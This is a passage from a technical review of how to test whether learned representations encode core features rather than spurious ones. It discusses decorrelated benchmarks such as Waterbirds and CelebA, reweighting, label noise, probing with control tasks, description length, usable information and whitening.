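w = cov(v, y) / (var(v) + λ/n)

where y is the quantity to predict, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, λ is zero, so a direction that barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance correlation.

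Emneby and colleagues fitted an unpenalised probe and a ridge probe to people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They swapped the values along each probe's direction between two people to see whether the model's guess moved to the other person's decade. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years more accurately, but swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as without a swap. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got by searching directly for a direction that influenced the output. They scored the probes on the same data they had fitted them to, so some of the unpenalised probe's accuracy may come from overfitting. But they saw the same pattern in a small network for which they had every possible input sequence up to the length they studied.

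Much of this debate does not affect Wang and Jordan's test, because their encoder makes no digit predictions to explain and only the downstream classifier needs to use the digit information. Ravichander and colleagues make an exception for this situation, writing that when someone later uses a representation for another task, probing can provide insight into what it contains, however the information got there.

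The objection does apply to a finished system that already has a classifier. In the ordinary Waterbirds network, for example, the last layer made poor use of the information in its representation.

Baker and colleagues suggest terms for distinguishing whether a representation carries information, whether that information is useful for some goal, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A flexible classifier tests for information about the digit, and a linear head tests for one usable format. Neither test can show how another program uses the representation.

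*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, proposes a stricter test of decoding. The researcher changes the input factors that the target quantity depends on, then checks whether the probe gives the correct new answer without retraining. For the digits, someone could close the loops of a 3 to make an 8 while keeping its colour and stroke thickness the same. An encoder that recorded only thickness would produce the same representation for both, so the classifier would still output "3". It would fail the stricter test even though it could score 70% on images with randomised colours.

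## Building data in which the label and the spurious attribute are unrelated

Wang and Jordan could easily decorrelate their digits because they chose the ink themselves. Photographs come with their backgrounds already in place. To decorrelate them, a researcher can make new images, sample equally from each group of images that share the same label and attribute (such as water birds on land), weight the images differently, or remove the attribute from the picture.

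### Making new images

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection covering 200 species, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious attribute. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "water bird", and all other species are labeled "land bird". The backgrounds are either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

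*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have the matching background. In the other two sets, half of each kind are on land and half on water.

Pasting breaks the link between the bird and everything in the background, including things nobody has listed. But the resulting pictures can look odd, and *SpurLens* (2025) warns that models may misclassify them simply because they are artificial. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs could therefore score badly for a reason unrelated to spurious attributes.

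Separating birds from backgrounds can take little manual work. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), an annotator spent just over four hours marking the birds in 287 Waterbirds images. The researchers trained a detector on these images and used it to separate bird from background in the full training set.

Dominoes is a more artificial design. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture from one of two classes that are harder to tell apart, such as coats and dresses. The bottom picture is the core feature, which determines the label, and the digit is the spurious attribute. The digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images, depending on the version. If the two classes are equally common, the 95% version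 has 47.5% of its images in each matching group and 2.5% in each mismatched group. The validation and test sets have 25% in each of the four groups. The joined digits and photographs that Shi and colleagues used follow the same plan.

### Taking equal numbers from each group

Researchers who use CelebA usually have to select from its existing pictures, because they can't paste a different sex onto a face. CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 true-or-false tags. In the usual task, hair colour is the label and sex is the spurious attribute. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) gives the shares as 44% dark-haired women, 41% dark-haired men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men.

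The smallest group limits how many images the researcher can keep. *MaskTune* (2022) reports 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images, so four equal groups would contain 5,548 images in total, or 3.4% of the set. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of water birds on land, so four equal groups would contain 224. If a classifier's true accuracy on one of these groups is 80%, an estimate from 56 images has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, and the error is larger if the researcher sets some of those images aside for fitting.

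The pictures of blond men may also be less varied than one would expect from their number, because CelebA has an average of 20 pictures per person. CelebA's recommended split puts all of a person's pictures in the same part. A researcher who draws a new subsample should do the same, or the classifier can recognise people from its training data.

Subsampling also requires a record of the attribute for every image. When there is none, some methods infer the groups from a classifier's mistakes. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, analyse a classifier whose answer follows the spurious attribute in a share 1 − ε of the images. If the attribute matches the label in a share ρ, the proportion of mismatched images among the classifier's mistakes is

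(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the background doesn't match the label in 72% of the mistakes, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. That helps Garg and colleagues, who want to train a network more on rare groups, but it is not accurate enough to decorrelate a test set. If a researcher took half of the images from the mistakes and half from the correct answers, the background would match the label in 28% of the first half and 99.9% of the second, so a representation that recorded only the background would score 64% overall.

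### Giving the images different weights

Instead of discarding images, a researcher can count some more heavily than others. The weight of an image with label y and attribute a is

w(y, a) = P(Y = y) P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

The group's share of the data is P(Y = y, A = a). Multiplying this by the weight gives P(Y = y) P(A = a), the share the group would have if the label and attribute were independent.

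In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 3,682 of the 4,795 images show land birds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If bird type and background were independent, there would be 3,682 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 2,729 images of land birds on land. There are actually 3,498, so each gets a weight of 2,729 / 3,498 = 0.78.

| Group | Images | Number if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 |
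| Land bird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.18 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.73 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four counts but assign the largest to water birds on water. That must be a mistake, because *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022) reports that 77% of the training images show land birds.

The weights are needed both to fit the classifier and to compute its accuracy. They leave the proportion of land birds at 77%, so a classifier that always predicts "land bird" is 77% accurate. A classifier trained on a useful representation therefore has to exceed 77%, not just 50%.

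Weighting uses more of the data than subsampling, but it can't make up for having so few images in a group. Each image of a water bird on land counts as almost 15 images, and the 56 of them carry 17% of the total weight. The effective sample size, commonly approximated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 1,190, compared with 4,795 actual images.

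If a group is empty, the formula divides by zero and there are no examples to subsample. The researcher then has to make new images or remove the attribute.

### Removing the attribute

Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version of Waterbirds with every bird on a plain grey background. They trained a network with labels on the usual correlated images and tested it on both versions. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones, which shows that it could tell the birds apart when the misleading backgrounds were removed.

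Removing the spurious attribute only works when it occupies its own part of the image, as a background does. Even then, the blank area left behind can mislead the classifier. In Dominoes, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the digit with a black rectangle. They noted that black may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels, so a classifier that relied on the digit could still rely on the black half. To find out what the representation contained, they fitted a new linear classifier on images in which all four combinations of label and digit were equally common.

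### Why a classifier should not learn from reversed data

In reversed data, the correlation has the opposite sign, so colour might match the digit in only 10% of images. Such data are a severe test for an existing classifier but are unsuitable for fitting a new one.

The table compares the four kinds of test data for the coloured digits, with a quarter of the labels flipped. The first two columns of scores are for an encoder that records only colour. The last column is for an encoder that records only the digit, assuming it handles grey ink as well as it handles red or green.

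| Test data | Colour only, classifier from correlated data | Colour only, classifier refitted on the same kind of data | Digit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Decorrelated | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Reversed | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| All digits in grey | 50% | 50% | 75% |

On reversed data, a classifier carried over from correlated data still predicts "3" for red and scores only 30%. A refitted classifier learns that red now means "8". It identifies the digit correctly in 90% of images and scores 70%, only five points below the encoder that recorded the digit perfectly. A researcher could easily mistake this score for success. The independence argument doesn't apply, because colour is not independent of the label in reversed data.

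If the label and the spurious attribute match in half of a test set, the other half can serve as a test set with the correlation reversed. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) separates the Waterbirds test images into an "Original" set, where bird and background match, and a "Flip" set, where they don't. A classifier that used only the background would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Its combined score would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the two separate scores are more informative when the classifier was trained on correlated data.

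Some newer benchmarks, such as Spawrious, have a reversed test set by design. The task in Spawrious is to classify dogs by breed. In its "many-to-many" version, each breed appears equally often on two backgrounds in the training set, and the test set swaps the pairings. This is suitable for testing a finished classifier, but to use Spawrious for Wang and Jordan's test, a researcher would have to collect images of every breed on every background and fit the downstream classifier on those.

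An "average accuracy" reported for Waterbirds may reflect data in which the label and background are correlated. According to the Waterbirds page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the dataset's makers compute accuracy for each group and then weight the groups by their shares of the training set. In 95% of training images, the background matches the bird. A classifier that used only the background would therefore have an average accuracy of 95% by this method, although it would misclassify half of the test images.

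### Wang and Jordan's CelebA scores

Wang and Jordan also ran experiments on CelebA. They chose pairs of tags, one as the label and one as the spurious attribute, and drew 5,000 training and 5,000 test images for each pair. The correlation between the two tags ranges from 0.76 to 0.89 in the training images and from −0.797 to 0.088 in the test images. Four of the seven pairs appear below, with accuracies for representations from a variational autoencoder and from CAUSAL-REP, which here learned from the labels. Numbers in parentheses show the spread.

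| Label | Spurious attribute | Test correlation | Variational autoencoder | CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Necklace | −0.787 | 0.485 (0.018) | 0.537 (0.022) |
| Black hair | Open mouth | −0.795 | 0.505 (0.010) | 0.594 (0.033) |
| Goatee | Male | 0.053 | 0.867 (0.165) | 0.728 (0.073) |
| Moustache | Male | 0.088 | 0.855 (0.212) | 0.787 (0.066) |

The first two rows use reversed test data and the last two use nearly decorrelated data, so comparing them does not establish that the autoencoder captures goatees much better than attractiveness. If both tags are equally common, a classifier that equated "attractive" with "necklace" would be right in about 90% of the training images but only 11% of the test images. A classifier that used sex to predict goatees would not face this reversal.

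Wang and Jordan also fitted the downstream classifiers on the correlated training images, so a score near 0.5 in the necklace row could come from the classifier relying on the necklace rather than from information missing from the representation.

The goatee row has a further problem, because only men have goatees or moustaches in Wang and Jordan's subsample. A reversed test set would need women with goatees, which probably explains why the correlations in this row stop near zero. When every goatee belongs to a man, the squared correlation equals the odds of a goatee divided by the odds of being male. With a correlation of 0.053, that ratio is 0.0028. If 90% of the test pictures showed men, about 2.5% of the pictures would show a goatee, and a classifier that always answered "no goatee" would score 97.5%. The ratio could also be this small because almost everyone in the test set is male.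 Wang and Jordan don't report the proportions, so it is unclear whether 0.867 is a good score.

### Attributes that remain correlated

Pasting a bird onto a random background decorrelates the background from the label but changes nothing inside the bird's outline. *ModelDiff* (2022), which compares what networks learn to rely on under different training methods, suggests that networks trained only on Waterbirds use yellow as a sign of a land bird. The evenly divided test set does not prevent this, because changing the background does not change the bird's color.

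The problem is likely to be worse with selected photographs. If CelebA's hair colours are balanced by sex, they can still correlate with age, make-up and the style of the photograph. Balancing all of these attributes quickly becomes impossible, since five two-valued attributes and a two-valued label already make 64 groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* that the groups recorded in real data often miss the source of a spurious correlation.

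Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on several benchmarks, including MetaShift, a collection of real photographs in which cats tend to be indoors and dogs outdoors.

| Training method | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
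| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 78.1% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 72.1% |

PDE and ElRep, two methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious attributes, are about 20 points better than ordinary training on Waterbirds but worse on MetaShift. Park and colleagues took the Waterbirds figures from other papers, so differences in tuning may contribute. Still, anyone who tested only on Waterbirds would get the wrong ranking for MetaShift.

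### Mistakes in the labels

Wrong labels unrelated to the spurious attribute lower the highest attainable score, as Wang and Jordan's deliberate flips do. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an error rate of about 4% for the species labels in CUB. For Waterbirds, a species error matters only if it changes the label from land bird to water bird or the reverse.

*MaskTune* reports that Waterbirds labels some land birds as water birds because of similar species names. A class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although all three are land-dwelling songbirds or close relatives of songbirds. Terns are on the list of seabirds, so a text search for "tern" probably also matched "Eastern" and "Western". With an average of 59 pictures per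 species, these three would account for 6% to 7% of the images labeled as water birds.

*MaskTune* also reports that some Places scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "land bird" could show both kinds. With such pictures removed and the species labels corrected, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Part of the rise may come from other differences in training, because Park and colleagues give 69.1% for ordinary training. Measured from that figure, the gain from cleaning the data would be about 12 points, which is still larger than many differences between methods.

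The tags in CelebA are less reliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently tagged 1,000 of the pictures. They disagreed about attractiveness in 377 cases and about blond hair in 101. In a larger check of selected tags, the researchers judged that 57.4% of the pictures tagged "goatee" and 55.8% of those tagged "necklace" had the wrong tag. They looked only at cropped faces, so the cropping may have removed some necklaces, and very short beards are hard to classify. Even so, three of the four rows above depend on tags that people often disagree about.

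Mistakes in the spurious attribute are especially harmful in rare groups. Wu and colleagues found that 4.2% of the pictures tagged "male" showed women. CelebA's training set has about 68,000 pictures with that tag, so some 2,900 of them could be of women. If these women are blond as often as the other women in the set, they would make up about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men". This is a rough estimate based on 21 errors in a sample of 500, and the true number may be much lower, because only 12 of the 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces that Wu and colleagues compared had contradictory tags for sex. It is still worth checking a rare group by eye before using it. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that methods that refit the last layer to improve worst-group accuracy rely heavily on well-annotated groups.

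### Encoders that have seen other data

The test is meant to show what an encoder learned from correlated data. It cannot show this if the encoder had already trained on other images in which the label and the attribute were less closely linked.

Most Waterbirds experiments have this problem because they start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes birds in many surroundings. Kirichenko and colleagues also started from such a network, and in one experiment they trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. It scored only 38.4% on the worst group of the original test images but 94% on birds against a grey background. Since the Waterbirds training images never showed a bird without its matching background, much of the network's ability to distinguish the birds probably came from ImageNet.

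Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights were not competitive with pretrained ones on Waterbirds, but fell behind by much less on CelebA. Pretraining can also add shortcuts. *ModelDiff* suggests that pretraining on ImageNet reduces reliance on the color yellow but makes networks treat human faces in the background as a sign of a land bird.

A high Waterbirds score from an encoder such as DINOv2, which was pretrained on a vast number of unlabeled images, shows that the representation contains information about the birds, but it can't show that unsupervised training captures the bird when bird and background are strongly correlated. To test that, a researcher has to train the encoder from scratch on the correlated images, as Wang and Jordan did with their digits.

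### Tuning on the test groups

If a researcher uses accuracy on decorrelated data to choose training settings, such as how long to train and how to alter the images, information about the label and the spurious attribute influences the encoder, even though the encoder never trains on a label.

*MaskTune* shows how much worst-group accuracy on CelebA can depend on having group labels in the validation set. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. When researchers used the group labels to choose this method's settings, its worst-group accuracy was 81.1%. Without those labels, it was 40.6%, which is below the 47.2% for ordinary training. For another method, Learning from Failure, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.2% to 24.4%.

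The Waterbirds validation set is divided as evenly as the test set, which makes this kind of tuning easy. Its makers chose that design to compare training methods under stable settings, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set. To test an unsupervised encoder fairly, a researcher can choose its settings using only unlabelled correlated images. The downstream classifier needs decorrelated data to choose its settings, but that data should be separate from the images used for the final score.

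## How the downstream classifier affects the score

The encoder stays fixed while the classifier is trained, but its score can still depend on how the classifier is fitted. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worst-group accuracy of a linear head on Waterbirds differed by 23.6 points depending on how the researchers rescaled Z before fitting it. The score therefore depends on both the representation and the classifier, and Wang and Jordan's appendix doesn't specify which classifier to use.

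In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the same point by comparing probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers.

The test requires choosing the classifier's form, how strongly to regularize its weights, whether to rescale Z, and how many labelled decorrelated images to use. By the independence argument, none of these choices can raise the score above chance if the encoder recorded only colour, but they can change the score a lot for any other encoder.

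### Linear and nonlinear classifiers

Hewitt and Liang trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the output of ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. A linear classifier was 97.2% accurate and a small neural network 97.3%, so the choice of classifier hardly mattered. In a second task, the classifiers predicted which word each word depends on grammatically. The simplest classifier was 89.0% accurate, a network with one hidden layer 92.3%, and a network with two 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure in a form that the simplest classifier can't use.

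A nonlinear classifier also handles cases like the earlier product example, where a linear head fails. But with enough labels, a flexible classifier can succeed even on a plain copy of the input, so its high score may reflect what it learned from the labels more than how the encoder arranged the information. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish the two.

### Control tasks

A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but its answers are random. Hewitt and Liang drew a random part of speech for each distinct word and gave that answer to every occurrence of the word. Grammar is no help with such a task, so the classifier has to memorise the answers word by word. It can only guess at words that were not in its training data. The measure is

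selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Classifier on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four classifiers have nearly the same accuracy. However, the control task shows that the large network could have memorised almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the probe, but dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) didn't, even though it was the most popular method.

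In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large network often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun. The linear head made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network picked up separate signs of plurals and proper nouns and combined them itself.

A weakness of selectivity is that the control score depends on the representation as well as the classifier. The linear head was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer makes it harder to identify the word, which hurts memorisation. If so, a representation can gain selectivity by losing information about word identity, without representing grammar any better.

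*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a sharper conflict between selectivity and other evidence. Its method, which prompts the language model for the answer, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap, the method's selectivity, was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. If those answers depend on the word and the representation identifies the word, the representation already supplies much of what the probe needs.

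Digit images have no equivalent of distinct words, but a control can use the spurious attributes instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar with language models, where the nuisance is a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

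For the digits, a researcher could shuffle the labels among images with the same colour and displacement. This breaks the link between shape and label but preserves any remaining correlation between colour or displacement and the label. In the earlier case of a 55% match between colour and digit, a classifier that used colour would score the same 52.5% on the shuffled labels. Only a real score above that level would be evidence that the classifier used shape.

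### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If a classifier assigns probability p to the true label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.42 bits when p is 0.75 and 2 bits when p is 0.25.

The receiver doesn't have the trained classifier, so the code has to account for it too. The simpler of two methods, the online code, works in blocks:

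1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a classifier, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver fit identical classifiers to the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the classifier's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever more labels.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their representations)

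where pᵢ is the classifier after block i. The code is short if the classifier learns the task from few examples.

The other method, the variational code, charges for the classifier's weights directly:

L = KL(q ‖ p₀) − E[ Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | zᵢ) ]

Here p₀ is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand, q is the distribution after fitting, and the expectation is over weights drawn from q. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p₀, so it is smaller for a simple classifier than for an intricate one.

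Voita and Titov compared accuracy with online code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. With ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the code took 173 kilobits for the real part-of-speech tags and 302 for the random control tags. The network was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. Across ten classifier settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

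Description length also measures effort, but its size still depends on the data. With a quarter of the digits' labels flipped, even a perfect classifier needs 0.811 bits per label. Encoding 10,000 labels takes 10,000 bits with a useless representation and at least 8,113 with a perfect one, so a representation can reduce the total by at most 19%. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, also object that as the dataset grows, the total grows without limit and the ranking of two representations can change.

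The choice of code may also matter for images. Voita and Titov found that their two codes, variational and online, agreed closely, but they cite earlier work in which the variational code compressed MNIST labels much less well than the online code did.

### Usable information

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, ignores the difficulty of extracting it. An encrypted message contains full information about the original text, although nobody without the key can read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed classifiers. For a representation Z, they first define the remaining uncertainty as

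H_V(Y | Z) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[Z](Y) ]

This is the lowest average loss that any classifier in V can achieve, where f[Z](Y) is the probability it gives to the true label. H_V(Y) is the corresponding loss without access to Z. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

V must also include classifiers that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. In the product example, Z has zero bits of usable information about the digit for a linear head and one bit for a classifier that can multiply.

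Under this definition, an encoder's output can also contain more usable information about the label than its input, even though processing can't add mutual information with the label. Decrypting a message similarly makes it readable without adding to its content.

Xu and colleagues show how much the set V matters. They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, from classifiers that compare a new example with stored ones. A two-layer neural network still recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

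Usable information improves on accuracy by making the classifier part of the definition and by taking the classifier's confidence into account. It can also allow for an attribute that the data do not fully decorrelate. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains it as the information in Z that is usable beyond what another variable provides. With colour as that variable, it is

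I_V(Z → Y | A) = H_V(Y | A) − H_V(Y | A, Z)

A researcher has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of images, however. Xu and colleagues prove that with N examples, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

4R + 2B √( 2 log(1/δ) / N )

where R measures how easily classifiers in V can fit random noise, and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. Suppose there are 10,000 digits and the classifiers' probabilities stay between 1% and 99%. At 90% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.33 bits. With a quarter of the labels flipped, no representation can provide more than 0.19 bits, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful here. The loss on held-out images is a more practical guide. Nor does usable information generally add up as Shannon's does, so a researcher can't simply divide a total into shares for shape and thickness.

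### Regularisation and high-variance directions

Regularisation constrains a classifier during fitting, most often by penalising large weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, only some settings of the weight penalty made networks more selective with little loss of accuracy. The penalty also affects which features a linear head relies on most, because features in Z differ in scale.

Holstege and colleagues derive this preference by rewriting the penalty. They first shift Z so that every number in it averages zero. They then describe each image by its coordinates c_k along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The variance along direction k is λ_k. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, √λ_k, so that every direction has variance 1. If a head has weight w_k along direction k, it needs the weight v_k = √λ_k w_k after whitening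 to give the same output:

Σ w_k c_k = Σ v_k (c_k / √λ_k)

The weight v_k therefore measures how much a direction contributes to the head's output on a typical image. In these terms, the usual penalty on the original weights is

Σ w_k² = Σ v_k² / λ_k

Suppose colour lies along a direction with variance 25 and shape along one with variance 1. A contribution of v_k = 1 adds a penalty of 1/25 along the colour direction and 1 along the shape direction. On correlated data, where both features predict the label, a penalised head will therefore tend to use colour.

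A linear head tends to favor high-variance directions even without a penalty on its weights. If it can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss moves towards the max-margin classifier, which is the head with the smallest Σ w_k² among those that give every training image a correct score of at least 1. High-variance directions need smaller weights to produce the same difference in score, so this classifier still favors them. Fitting the head to whitened data removes this advantage because every direction then has the same variance.

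Standardisation, a more common kind of preprocessing, gives each number in Z a variance of 1 but leaves the numbers correlated. If two standardised numbers have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along one diagonal direction and 0.1 along the other, so the penalties for using the two directions still differ by a factor of 19.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening in a simulation where the spurious feature had five times the scale of the core feature and matched the label in 90% of training examples. They prove a formula for the whitened head's weights when there are many examples and even more noise features. With the simulation's values, the formula gives the core feature a weight of 0.97 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.004. After accounting for its larger scale, the spurious feature contributes about 2% as much as the core feature.

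In experiments on real data, Holstege and colleagues used labels to fine-tune a ResNet-50 image network for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. They then froze these encoders and fitted linear heads to the correlated training data. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of a negation such as "not".

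On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, so standardisation was about ten points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not lie along high-variance directions, and that the MultiNLI task may require negation.

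Whitening loses no information as long as it keeps every direction that varies, so these gains came from the head. The Waterbirds figures are for heads trained on correlated data, whereas Wang and Jordan train their classifier on decorrelated data. The closest comparison is with the heads that Holstege and colleagues fitted to group-balanced images, following Deep Feature Reweighting. With those heads, whitening also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets.

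A penalty can still hurt on balanced data, because it discourages the classifier from using a core feature that has low variance. The small number of images may also explain part of the gain from whitening. Unlike the standard Waterbirds validation set, the one the researchers used was as skewed as the training set and contained only 13 water birds on land. Each balanced sample therefore had at most 52 images, and the researchers averaged ten heads trained on such samples. Whitening might help less with thousands of balanced images.

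Whitening is based on the guess that high-variance directions are spurious. When the core feature has the highest variance, whitening removes the classifier's useful preference for that feature. It can also magnify noise, especially when Z has about as many dimensions as there are images, because some directions then have almost no measured variance. Holstege and colleagues adjust the variance estimates to prevent this.

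It is also unclear how far the results apply to encoders trained without labels. The researchers tested DINO, which learns from unlabelled images, but they also fine-tuned it with labels. Ink colour could easily have a high variance in an autoencoder's representation of the digits. Fitting the head with and without whitening would show whether the score depends on that variance.

If the encoder has already mixed the core and spurious features into one number, rescaling cannot recover the core feature exactly because, as Ye and colleagues point out, the head must amplify both parts together. In their simplified model from earlier, the best predictor on correlated data gave the core feature s a weight of 0.2. Suppose an encoder stores only that mixture, Z = 0.2s + 0.8u. On shifted data, u is pure noise with variance 0.25. Multiplying Z by 5 restores s to full size but also produces noise with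 variance 4. If s also has variance 4, the best multiplier is 2.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 2, half the variance of s.

### The number of labelled images

Whitney and colleagues use an artificial task to show why a score at one sample size can mislead. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label records whether an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. One representation is the label with a 10% chance of error, and the other is the original string. With 50 labelled examples, a classifier gets 90% accuracy from the noisy label and close to chance from the string. With somewhat more than 100 examples, it can work out the secret positions by solving linear equations, so its accuracy from the string rises to 100%, while the noisy label still gives 90%.

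The same could happen with the digits. One encoder might record only stroke thickness, in a form that a classifier can learn from a few dozen images. Stroke thickness allowed a score of 70% in the earlier example. Another encoder might record the full shape in a more complicated form, so that the classifier needs thousands of images to reach 75%. A test with 100 images would rank the thickness encoder higher. Whitney and colleagues report that rankings also changed with sample size in their experiments on real data.

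Some researchers recommend plotting the classifier's loss on new data against the number of labelled examples. Accuracy can be plotted the same way. An ordinary test uses a single number of labelled examples, so it gives one point on this curve. Mutual information corresponds to the loss with unlimited data, and description length corresponds to the area under the loss curve up to the chosen number of examples.

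Their own measures begin with a target loss ε. The ε sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach it. Surplus description length adds up the excess loss before that point:

Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the average loss of classifiers fitted to n examples. These measures show how many labels a representation saves, but someone has to choose the target. For the digits with flipped labels, no classifier can average less than 0.811 bits per label, so a target below that is unreachable. A result is also still specific to one way of fitting the classifier.

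To draw the curve, a researcher can roughly double the number of training images at each step, repeat each size with several random samples, and keep the test images fixed. In small samples, colour can correlate with the label by chance. Even when the two are independent, roughly a quarter of 100-image samples will have fewer than 45 or more than 55 images whose colour matches the label. A head biased toward high-variance directions could learn this chance correlation. Taking equal numbers from each group makes it less likely, although random label flips can still create a small correlation.

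A curve that is still rising at the largest size suggests that more labels would help. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the classifier has reached its limit, because accuracy may still rise with more labels. In the example with 100 bits, accuracy stays near 50% for a long time and then rises sharply.

### Baselines

Whatever the classifier, the encoder's score needs three comparisons that use the same kind of classifier, the same sample sizes and equally careful tuning.

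One baseline is a classifier trained directly on pixels. Comparing against it shows whether the encoder made the digit easier to learn. A linear classifier may do badly on pixels when the digits' positions vary, while a large network trained with many labels may not need the encoder.

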